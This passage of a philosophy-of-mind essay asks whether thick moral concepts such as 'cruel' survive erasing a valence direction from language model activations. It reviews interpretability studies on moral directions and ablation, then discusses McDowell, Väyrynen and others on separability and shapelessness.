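Information about the verdict can also overlap with information about the standard. Liga and colleagues computed a moral direction, from phrases about other standards to moral phrases, and a verdict direction, from unacceptable acts to acceptable ones. When the prompt did not contain "morally", adding the moral direction made the models judge everything more harshly, including non-moral matters. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from –0.01 to –0.47 across models. At –0.47, projecting out the verdict direction would also remove 22% of the moral direction's squared length. Erasing valence could therefore remove a little information about the standard, even in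 a sample that balances good and bad acts within each standard.

#### Kinds of moral concern

Reblitz-Richardson examined finer distinctions, between six categories of moral concern such as fairness, loyalty and care. The six probe directions are distinct but share a common component, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Deleting that component would test whether a model can still tell unfairness from betrayal without whatever the categories have in common. Reblitz-Richardson does not run this test, but we can work out what would happen to the directions. If six directions of length 1 all have a cosine similarity of c with one another, the share of each one's squared length that lies along their average is

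(1 + 5c) / 6,

which is 0.38 when c is 0.26. Deleting the average would leave 62% of each direction, and the remaining parts would have a cosine similarity of –0.2 with one another. They would be further apart than before, so the categories would probably stay distinguishable.

This calculation uses the weights of trained probes, which often differ from the directions an eraser needs to delete. Reblitz-Richardson also computed the differences between the mean vectors of moral and neutral sentences, which are closer to what LEACE removes. In the first layer, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes. By the same formula, deleting the shared component would remove about half of each direction, more than for the probes.

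The common component may not be valence, though. The probes learned to separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not good acts from bad ones, so the component they share could be the information that a sentence raises a moral issue. Sentences about a rescue and a betrayal would both contain that information, so deleting it might not remove the difference between good and bad.

Reblitz-Richardson's comparison with non-moral concepts can't settle this. Those concepts include sentiment, but the 0.013 figure is the average similarity among the non-moral directions, so it doesn't measure how close sentiment is to the moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson recommends a control using emotional sentences unrelated to morality, but did not run it.

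Reblitz-Richardson deleted the directions one at a time in OLMo-2 7B. Deleting the direction for one category affected the model's continuations of prompts about that category more than its other continuations, and the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as preliminary because the experiment did not include a comparison with random directions. The edit also removes information about the kind of moral concern and keeps the evaluation, which is the opposite of what the thick-concept experiment needs.

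### Effects on other judgements

Two further studies edited an evaluative direction and then measured a different judgement, which is the right order for testing a thick concept. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For a second set, they added an irrelevant object whose price varied. For example, a narrator donating a kidney notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

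People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05), but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from –10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at –3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water in villages at 9.29. The effect persisted when Cho and colleagues matched the sentences for predictability, so unusual sentences alone don't explain it. Larger closed models mostly rated grammar correctly.

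Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated much more closely with morality (0.73) than with the actual prices. This result is harder to interpret because the prompt asked for the economic value of the sentence, which a model could reasonably have taken to include the kidney donation as well as the watch.

#### Deleting a direction and flipping it

Cho and colleagues found a morality direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 bad acts from the average for 48 good ones. Projecting this direction out, which they call single ablation, did not produce reliable results in their validation tests. They therefore doubled the amount they subtracted. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, a vector x becomes

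x″ = x − 2(v · x)v.

This double ablation turns a strongly positive position along v into an equally strong negative one. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. But the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings moved closer to people's when the edit was in some of the middle layers. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B gave similar results. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change.

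Double ablation removes no moral information, although Cho and colleagues describe it as doing so. It is a reflection, so applying it twice restores the original vector. A new linear probe could make exactly the same predictions as the old one by reversing its weight along v. The model's later layers, like a frozen classifier, respond differently because the signal they receive is reversed, not removed. The edit therefore doesn't count as step 3, and a new valence probe in step 4 would do as well as before.

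Single ablation, which closely resembles mean projection, does delete something, and its failure is informative. But Cho and colleagues edited one layer at a time, so later layers may have rebuilt the moral information from what was left. Erasing it at every layer would better test whether the model needs it.

Their results still suggest that evaluation can interfere with judgements that shouldn't depend on it. If researchers erased valence and then asked the model itself whether an act was planned in advance, its answers might get better. An improvement would show that its original answers had partly reflected whether the act was bad. A comparison between *cruel* and a descriptive concept would have to allow for this, because the erasure could improve the model's judgements about the descriptive concept while worsening its judgements about *cruel*.

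#### From kind to cruel

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied cruelty directly, but as a property of words. They used the embedding matrix, which contains the vector a model assigns to each token before any layer processes it. For each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel or beautiful–ugly, they computed a direction by averaging the differences between the vectors in ten pairs of opposites.

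In three Gemma-3 models, the positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with survey ratings from 1,750 people, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.7. The 28 scales also overlapped. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation across them, and the most important was close to good–bad.

Kozlowski and colleagues then moved each word along one scale, by 35% of its vector's length, and asked the model which of two opposites it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate "winter" with "kind". The more closely two scales were aligned, the more moving a word along one changed the model's answers about the other. In the smallest model, the average change reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

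An eraser that deletes a good–bad direction should also affect *cruel*, but the size of the effect is hard to predict from the angle alone. Many pairs of scales had a cosine similarity between 0.1 and 0.3. If kind–cruel had a similarity of 0.3 with the deleted direction, 91% of its squared length would remain. A probe could still lose much more than 9% of its performance, because words' positions along two directions can be strongly correlated even when the directions are nearly at right angles. Kozlowski and colleagues found stronger relationships between positions than the angles alone would suggest.

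They also found that whitening the embeddings, which removes correlations between directions, lowered agreement with people's ratings by about 20% on average. They conclude that the overlap between scales is part of what the words mean rather than an accident of how the model stores them. LEACE also whitens vectors, but it reverses the whitening afterwards, so this loss does not apply to it directly. Still, the result suggests that a version of *cruel* without its overlap with *bad* might match people's use of the word less well.

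Kozlowski and colleagues edited an evaluative direction, as the thick-concept experiment would, but they added it instead of erasing it. They also tested single words such as "winter", whereas the thick-concept experiment requires descriptions of acts that don't use the word "cruel".

### Earlier work on utility and sentiment

*evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest of these studies to covering steps 3 and 4. It used the part of ETHICS that ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person involved. It compared several ways of finding a direction for utility in Llama-2-7b-chat, and tested each direction by using it to classify scenarios, steer the model's output and remove information.

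Removing the difference between the class means worked about as well as LEACE, as the guardedness theorem would suggest. Removing directions found by logistic regression worked less well. The researchers suspected that these directions reflected patterns that happened to help with classification but that later layers did not use.

The researchers also trained new classifiers after the removal. A linear classifier trained on the same scenarios as the eraser performed at chance, but one trained on separate scenarios from the same dataset did better, so some information about utility remained. They did not carry out step 5, testing a second concept on the edited vectors. Their label also measured pleasantness, not approval.

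Curt Tigges and colleagues studied sentiment in the same year, but they measured only the models' own answers after deleting a direction, so they skipped steps 4 and 5. The later study of a valence axis in Qwen3-4B included step 4, but the new probe succeeded, which showed that step 3 had failed.

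## What survival or collapse would show

Suppose researchers run the experiment well. They fit the eraser on separate acts, find no more valence in the edited vectors than the described facts would predict, and compare *cruel* with a matched descriptive concept. A clear result would still be about the vectors. To draw a conclusion about the concept *cruel*, philosophers would need further premises, most of which are open to dispute.

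### From survival to separability

If a classifier can still pick out the cruel acts, a separabilist might argue as follows.

1. The edited vectors contain no information about whether an act is good or bad.
2. A classifier that uses only these vectors can tell which new acts are cruel.
3. If a classifier can do this, some non-evaluative pattern has the same extension as *cruel*.
4. If some non-evaluative pattern has the same extension as *cruel*, then *cruel* consists of a descriptive part and an evaluative part.
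5. Therefore *cruel* consists of a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

Premise 4 is the easiest to reject, because two concepts can cover the same things without either containing the other. In Väyrynen's parallel case, a philosopher who thinks that goodness is not a natural property can still hold that all and only the intrinsically good things increase utility.

Survival could therefore be evidence against the stronger shapelessness thesis, that cruel acts share no descriptive pattern at all, but it would not establish separability. Even this weaker conclusion depends on premise 3.

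#### A pattern borrowed from insiders

McDowell's outsider does not try to understand why a community admires some acts and condemns others. A language model, by contrast, learned from text by people who called acts cruel because they cared about the victims. To predict their words, the model had to group acts much as they did, and erasing valence afterwards does not undo the grouping. The classifier may therefore be like an outsider who has been given the insiders' grouping of acts without their praise and blame.

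The earlier sample with equal numbers of cruel acts, rude acts, kind acts and justified harms shows how this could happen. In that sample, h is 1 if somebody knowingly inflicted suffering and 0 otherwise, and v is +1 for good acts and −1 for bad ones. After LEACE removed v, no classifier could distinguish a cruel act from a justified harm.

Now suppose that an earlier layer of the model has already combined the two numbers into a third, k, which is 1 if an act is both harmful and bad and 0 otherwise. The good acts have a mean of (1/2, 1, 0) and the bad acts have a mean of (1/2, −1, 1/2), so LEACE deletes the direction (0, 2, −1/2). This leaves h and the quantity

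v + 4k,

which is 3 for cruel acts, −1 for rude acts and 1 for both kind acts and justified harms. A linear probe can now identify every cruel act, including those in boundary pairs, because the model used valence before the eraser removed it. A nonlinear valence probe would expose the problem here, since 1 means good and any other value means bad. In a real model the signs might be much fainter.

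Graff (2024) argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share a human form of life. If Graff is right, the classifier benefits indirectly from an understanding that McDowell's outsider lacks.

A separabilist can reply that the origin of a pattern does not determine its content. People first sorted gold from other metals because they valued it, yet anyone can describe its chemical nature without valuing it. This reply works against the stronger shapelessness thesis, that there is no descriptive pattern to find by any route, but not against McDowell's claim about the outsider, who had to learn the concept without help from evaluation.

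The reply also assumes that the borrowed pattern is descriptive, unlike k. To check this, researchers could ask people to record descriptive facts about each act and train a classifier on those facts alone. If it did as well as the classifier that used the edited vectors, researchers could explain the result without the model's own grouping. People might record pain, consent and motive only because they already know what makes acts cruel, so the list of facts should come from people who don't know which concept the study is about.

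#### A test set is not an extension

The extension of *cruel* includes every possible cruel act, but the classifier is tested on only a few hundred acts. If it makes no mistakes on 400 acts, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.75%. That bound applies only to acts chosen in the same way, whereas McDowell and Kirchin are concerned with acts that combine facts in ways nobody has considered.

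Human speakers, like the classifier, have only shown mastery of a finite number of cases, so it is fairer to compare the classifier with its own performance before erasure than with perfection. People could write new variations that reverse a verdict, such as one in which refusing to share chocolate with a child is kind because the child's teeth are at risk. If the classifier followed these reversals as well after erasure as before, even as the variations became stranger, the case for shapelessness would be weaker, though no number of successes would refute shapelessness.

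Väyrynen argues in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* that a gift that would be generous from a pauper may not be generous from a millionaire, so the set of generous things depends on the context. He therefore thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether somebody can master "the" extension of a thick concept. A classifier can learn at most the extension that the labellers' standards determine.

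#### Thick evaluation may remain

Roberts sets out the view that thick concepts are evaluative in themselves. On this view, the evaluation of an act as cruel remains after valence is erased, so the survival of the concept's extension is not evidence of a non-evaluative pattern.

Researchers could try to show that the remaining evaluation explains nothing further. If recorded facts about pain, consent and motive are enough to identify the cruel acts, nobody needs a thick evaluation to explain the classifier's success. But Kirchin could object that some of these facts are evaluative too. He thinks many concepts fall in a grey area between the evaluative and the non-evaluative, and he suggests that even *similar* and *relevant* may count as evaluative.

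Väyrynen defines evaluation more narrowly than Kirchin, as information that something is good or bad in some way. The experiment can test separability only in roughly this sense. A philosopher who accepts Kirchin's broader sense could agree with every measurement and still deny that erasing valence had removed the evaluation.

#### A pattern that nobody can grasp

A linear probe for *cruel* might consist of 2,048 weights and a constant. These numbers specify a kind of pattern, but a person could hardly use them as a concept in place of *cruel*. The outsider in McDowell's argument is supposed to understand what cruel acts have in common.

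Väyrynen points out that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so it would not follow just because the descriptive patterns were too complex for language or thought. Success on new acts would also show that the remaining pattern was unlike the earlier coin-toss concept, on which no classifier could do better than chance.

Yet the pattern may be simple only in the model's representation. The probe's formula applies to vectors that the model learned to produce from evaluative text. Until someone can say what the probe's weights measure without using evaluative words, survival would show that a pattern exists, but not whether it is descriptive.

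### Learning from a finite number of examples

A well-known argument against shapelessness also starts from learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) use it against moral particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. Applied to *cruel*, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. People learn the word "cruel" from a finite number of examples and go on to apply it to new acts.
2. They can do this only if the acts share a pattern that the examples reveal.
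3. People decide whether the word applies on the basis of descriptive information.
4. So the pattern is descriptive, and *cruel* is not shapeless.

Their example of how descriptive information alone can change a moral judgement is a broken promise. Someone judges that breaking it was wrong, then learns that doing so saved a life and decides it was right. When they learn that it also led to many more deaths, they return to their original verdict.

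A defender of shapelessness can accept premises 1 to 3 and reject the conclusion. Someone who hears that a life was at stake may treat this as important because they value lives. In that case, the examples share an evaluative pattern, which people learn by coming to understand what matters to others.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument is that predication supervenes on nature, meaning that a word can't apply to one thing and not to another unless the two differ in what they are like. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, rejects this argument and finds no compelling reason in their work to think that shapelessness is false. The coin-toss concept meets the supervenience condition, since it never treats identical acts differently, but it has no pattern to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) suggests that their case may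 depend on the controversial view that moral words have descriptive definitions.

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy denies that learning from examples requires similarities that only a believer in principles could accept. According to Blomberg, Dancy thinks neural networks and prototype theories show that mastering a shapeless concept is at least possible.

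#### What a trained network adds

In 2013, Guarini tested this idea with a small network that classified cases of killing and letting die as "permissible" or "impermissible". The network received each case one phrase at a time, covering who acted, what they did, their motive and the consequence. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

The network received no information about which cases were similar, but it arranged them in a 24-dimensional space, where the direction of greatest variation separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Guarini interprets its behaviour in terms of contributory standards, which specify features that always count in the same direction, though by different amounts in different cases. This conflicts with Dancy's view that a feature can count for one act and against another. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*,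 Guarini questioned on logical and empirical grounds whether Dancy's particularism could explain moral analogies.

A network can learn without anyone giving it a rule, which supports Dancy's claim about learning. But once training ends, the network's weights define a finite formula. If the formula works on new cases, those cases share a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. Guarini's network can't show that the open-ended variety of real acts also shares a pattern, because its cases involved only two actions, six motives and eight consequences.

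Descriptive input also doesn't put a network in the outsider's position. Guarini's network received descriptions, but it formed its own distinction between permissible and impermissible acts because it had learned from a person's verdicts. A nonlinear classifier for *cruel* could similarly use its training labels to learn a substitute for valence from the facts that remain after erasure.

A language model represents a much wider variety of acts than Guarini's network, but its vectors already mix description with evaluation. Erasure is meant to remove the evaluation and keep the variety. If a thick concept's extension survives erasure, that would be some evidence that its examples share a pattern other than good and bad. Jackson, Pettit and Smith and their critics disagree about whether there is such a pattern. Survival would not show that people use the pattern when they learn the word.

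### From collapse to inseparability

If the classifier fails after erasure, an opponent of separabilism might argue in the other direction.

1. After erasure, classifiers can no longer pick out the cruel acts.
2. If a non-evaluative pattern had the same extension as *cruel*, at least one of the classifiers would have found it.
3. So no non-evaluative pattern has the same extension as *cruel*.
4. If there is no such pattern, *cruel* does not consist of a descriptive part and an evaluative part.
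5. Therefore *cruel* does not consist of a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

Premise 2 fails if the sample made collapse inevitable, for example because every bad act in it is cruel. It also fails if the eraser deleted the facts that make up the pattern.

#### Why complete erasure must remove some description

The predictions derived from the philosophical theories depend on the assumptions that the vectors contain every relevant descriptive fact, and that the eraser removes all information about good and bad but nothing else. These assumptions can't both be true if value supervenes on description, meaning that acts can't differ in value without differing descriptively. A complete description would then determine an act's value, so an eraser that makes value unpredictable must delete part of the description.

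The two sentences about the medic differ only in whether the medic's purpose was to get the bullet out or to get the guards laughing. That purpose is a descriptive fact, and it makes one act good and the other bad. In a sample of only this pair, complete erasure would have to delete the purpose. But McDowell's outsider knows the purpose and lacks only an understanding of why it matters. If a classifier fails because it lacks that fact, its failure doesn't show whether the outsider would fail.

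Linear erasure comes closer to the outsider's position, since it can remove the linear signal for valence while leaving the facts in a more complicated form. Researchers should train probes for purpose, pain and consent as well as for cruelty. If these facts remain easy to recover but even a nonlinear classifier with plenty of examples can't learn *cruel*, missing facts are unlikely to be the reason. If the classifier can still learn an equally varied descriptive concept from the same number of examples, the result would be good evidence for McDowell's prediction.

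#### Separable concepts can collapse too

Premise 4 is false if Elstein and Hurka are right, because on their analyses an evaluation can help fix a concept's extension and still be a separate part of the concept. They distinguish global evaluations, such as that a courageous act is good because it involves accepting a risk, from embedded ones, such as that the act's goal is worth the risk.

Väyrynen notes that we can settle whether a goal is good and a harm is bad before we ask whether an act is courageous. So if *courageous* collapsed only when researchers erased the value of goals from the network's representations, this would show that a goal's value is part of what makes an act courageous, but not that the concept praises the acts it covers.

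#### When description runs out

Väyrynen also argues that even a real gap in a thick concept's descriptive content need not be evidence of evaluation.

1. The descriptions and embedded evaluations in a thick word's meaning do not settle its extension.
2. The word's whole meaning does settle its extension, at least within a context.
3. So a global evaluation must be part of the meaning.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else could fill the gap. Väyrynen thinks context can fill it for *selfish*, by determining how large a gain for others an agent may pass up before the word applies. Most people don't think spending £100 on shoes is selfish, even though the money would do more good if given to famine relief, but a shopper can coherently wonder whether it is.

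Non-evaluative words such as "tall" leave the same kind of gap. Moral standards may set the threshold for *selfish* in one conversation, but a social convention could set it in another, and psychologists could choose a threshold for a study. Two people can agree that it is selfish to prefer ten units of happiness for oneself to eleven for others, but disagree about whether it is wrong.

The description at least ranks selfish acts. Preferring ten units for oneself to twenty for others is more selfish than preferring ten for oneself to eleven for others. *Courageous* is less determinate because it depends on several things, including the size of the risk, the value of the goal and the agent's resistance to fear, and the word's meaning doesn't determine how to weigh them. *Painful* is indeterminate in the same way, though it isn't evaluative in the relevant sense. A day of mild, constant pain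 may be more or less painful than a day of short, severe attacks, depending on how much weight we give to duration and intensity.

Thrasymachus, in Plato's *Republic*, is contemptuous of justice but still seems to be talking about the same subject as people who praise it. This is some evidence that people share more than the idea of whatever makes distributions good when they use *just*, although their disagreement about what the relevant quality is may suggest otherwise.

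Erasing valence could turn a gap of this kind into a collapse. Suppose keeping ten units when others lose fifteen as a result counts as selfish between flatmates but not in a shoe shop. If people also disapprove of it only between flatmates, the classifier can use valence to infer which standard applies. After erasure, it still has the amounts but may be unable to tell whether the act counts as selfish. The collapse would show that valence had carried information about the standard, but *selfish* could still have no evaluation in its meaning.

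This is different from a general shortage of context, which would hurt the classifier before erasure too. Researchers could state the context in every description and rerun the test. If *selfish* then survived, the earlier failure would have come from a missing standard.

### Mixed outcomes

#### Ordinary cases survive and boundary pairs fail

The most likely result may be that a classifier can still distinguish cruel acts from most others but fails on boundary pairs. This is one of the least informative results, because Roberts's view and Elstein and Hurka's analyses both allow for it, and the four-way sample produced it by arithmetic alone.

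It would help to know which pairs fail.

| Difference between the two acts | Example | Possible explanation if only these pairs fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's purpose | Cutting a prisoner's leg to remove a bullet or to amuse guards | The eraser removed information about motives. |
| The value of the goal | Entering a burning house for a baby or an umbrella | An embedded evaluation helps to fix the extension, as Elstein and Hurka think. |
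| An unusual circumstance | Refusing a child chocolate with or without a risk to her teeth | New facts change the verdict in ways that no learned description anticipates, as defenders of shapelessness expect. |
| The degree of some quality | Keeping slightly more or far more than one's share | Context sets a threshold that the vectors do not contain, as Väyrynen would expect. |

A linear probe might also fail on unusual circumstances because it adds up features, each of which always counts in the same direction. Interrupting someone is usually rude but can be tactful, and the probe can't capture this unless the model has already combined the relevant facts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, believers in moral principles can accept that a consideration counts differently in different cases, provided that a finite set of conditions determines when. A nonlinear classifier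 could in principle learn those conditions. If it succeeded where the linear probe failed, shapelessness would not explain the failure.

A mixed outcome would fit well with the intermediate view of Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who compare moral generalisations to "tigers have stripes", which is true although some tigers lack them. *Cruel* could likewise have a descriptive pattern that holds in normal conditions but has exceptions that people need judgement to recognise.

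#### *Cruel* and *courageous* come apart

If only one of the two concepts survives, the philosophers' theories offer several explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rebecca Stangl's view that vices always count against an act, whereas a virtue can count for or against it. Mercy, for example, can help make an act wrong by causing the agent to miss the target of another virtue, justice. If courage is similar, some courageous acts will be bad, while cruel acts will always be bad in at least one respect.

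Such a difference would affect the statistics before it told us anything about separability. Suppose that a share p of the good acts and a share q of the bad acts in a sample are courageous, and that within each group the courageous acts score d above the others. LEACE gives the good and bad acts the same mean score, so the good courageous acts score above the bad acts that are not courageous by

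(1 − p + q)d.

If half of the good acts and none of the bad acts are courageous, the gap in mean score between good courageous acts and bad acts that are not courageous is 0.5d. If a fifth of the bad acts are also courageous, the gap rises to 0.7d. If the scores are again normally distributed with an AUC of 0.95 within each group, the AUC for comparing these two kinds of act is 0.795 in the first sample and about 0.875 in the second. *Courageous* could therefore appear more robust than *cruel* simply because people can think of bad acts that are courageous.

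Elstein and Hurka's analysis suggests that *courageous* might instead collapse before *cruel* if researchers also erased the value of goals and harms. Courage always requires a comparison between the goal and the risk, while many cruel acts involve obvious suffering and an obvious wish to cause it.

A difference that remained after researchers matched the samples would be evidence for Väyrynen's suggestion that thick concepts are not a uniform class. A single clean collapse would also count against Hare, because his claim covers every thick concept. McDowell needs only one exception to that claim, so he could accept that *cruel* survives.

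Non-cognitivists could hold that serious moral concepts such as *cruel* and *courageous* have a descriptive shape, but that words such as "funny" and "gross" have none because people use them merely to vent a reaction. Blomberg says this option had received no attention in the debate. Adding "funny" and "gross" to the experiment would help test whether they lack a descriptive shape.

### The model, the usage and the concept

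The experiment directly supports a conclusion about the model. For example, it could show that a certain kind of classifier can identify cruel acts from the vectors at layer 12 after LEACE has removed valence. This conclusion requires no theory of meaning, but it leaves open whether the model uses the same information as the classifier when it calls an act cruel.

Results from one model and one set of labels are not enough to support a conclusion about how writers of the training text use "cruel." The vectors reflect how millions of writers described events, but the cruelty labels come from a few annotators, who may apply the word differently. The model may also have missed a pattern that another would find. Similar results from models trained on different texts, and from annotators in different communities, would make it more plausible that the pattern reflects how people use the word.

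Even a perfect account of how people use a word might not give its extension. People sometimes avoid a word that is true of something because it would imply something they don't mean. For example, annotators might not call surgery without anaesthetic cruel because that would seem to blame the surgeon. Väyrynen warns that patterns of application can diverge from extension in this way, even in a stable community. Conversely, someone can recommend "focused brutality" against terrorists without misunderstanding the word "brutal". If annotators withhold "cruel" whenever they approve of an act, a collapse on boundary pairs may reflect a rule of conversation rather than which acts are cruel.

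We can draw conclusions about the concept itself only if we also assume that people mostly apply it correctly. Suppose everyone in a city believes that justice is whatever serves the ruler. A model trained on their writing could learn to identify the distributions they call just, and a classifier might still identify them perfectly after we erase valence. But the descriptive pattern it used would reflect their theory of justice, which could be false. The same problem could arise for *cruel* if a community overlooked the suffering of animals or slaves.

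### Moral realism and non-cognitivism

The results would be only weak evidence about whether moral judgements express beliefs or attitudes. Blomberg considers how five non-cognitivists would respond to McDowell's argument, and only Hare insists that an outsider could master every thick concept. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson did not think that people apply moral concepts in the way McDowell's argument requires, and Ayer called them pseudo-concepts. Blackburn and Gibbard can accept that the outsider would sometimes fail, and Gibbard finds this plausible. A clean collapse would therefore be a problem for Hare but would have little effect on the other four positions.

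If the extensions survived, that would remove one objection to Hare, but it would not support his view of evaluation. Kirchin notes that cognitivists can be separabilists too. They can treat the evaluative part of *cruel* as a belief that the act is bad, and this belief would be as separable from the description as an attitude of disapproval.

Moral realists, who hold that some moral judgements are true independently of what anyone thinks, can also accept either outcome. McDowell is a realist of a kind and expects some concepts to collapse. A reductive naturalist, who identifies moral properties with properties describable in non-evaluative terms, would prefer survival because it might point to such a property. But the classifier could at best show that this property and the moral one occur together in the acts tested.

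Collapse would threaten reductive naturalism only if it established the stronger shapelessness thesis. Other naturalists could accept even that thesis because, as Väyrynen points out, a property can be natural even if only evaluative words pick it out. He compares the case with pain. The physical states that underlie pain in different creatures may share no physical pattern, but functionalists, who define pain by its causes and effects, can still hold that everything in the mind is physical.
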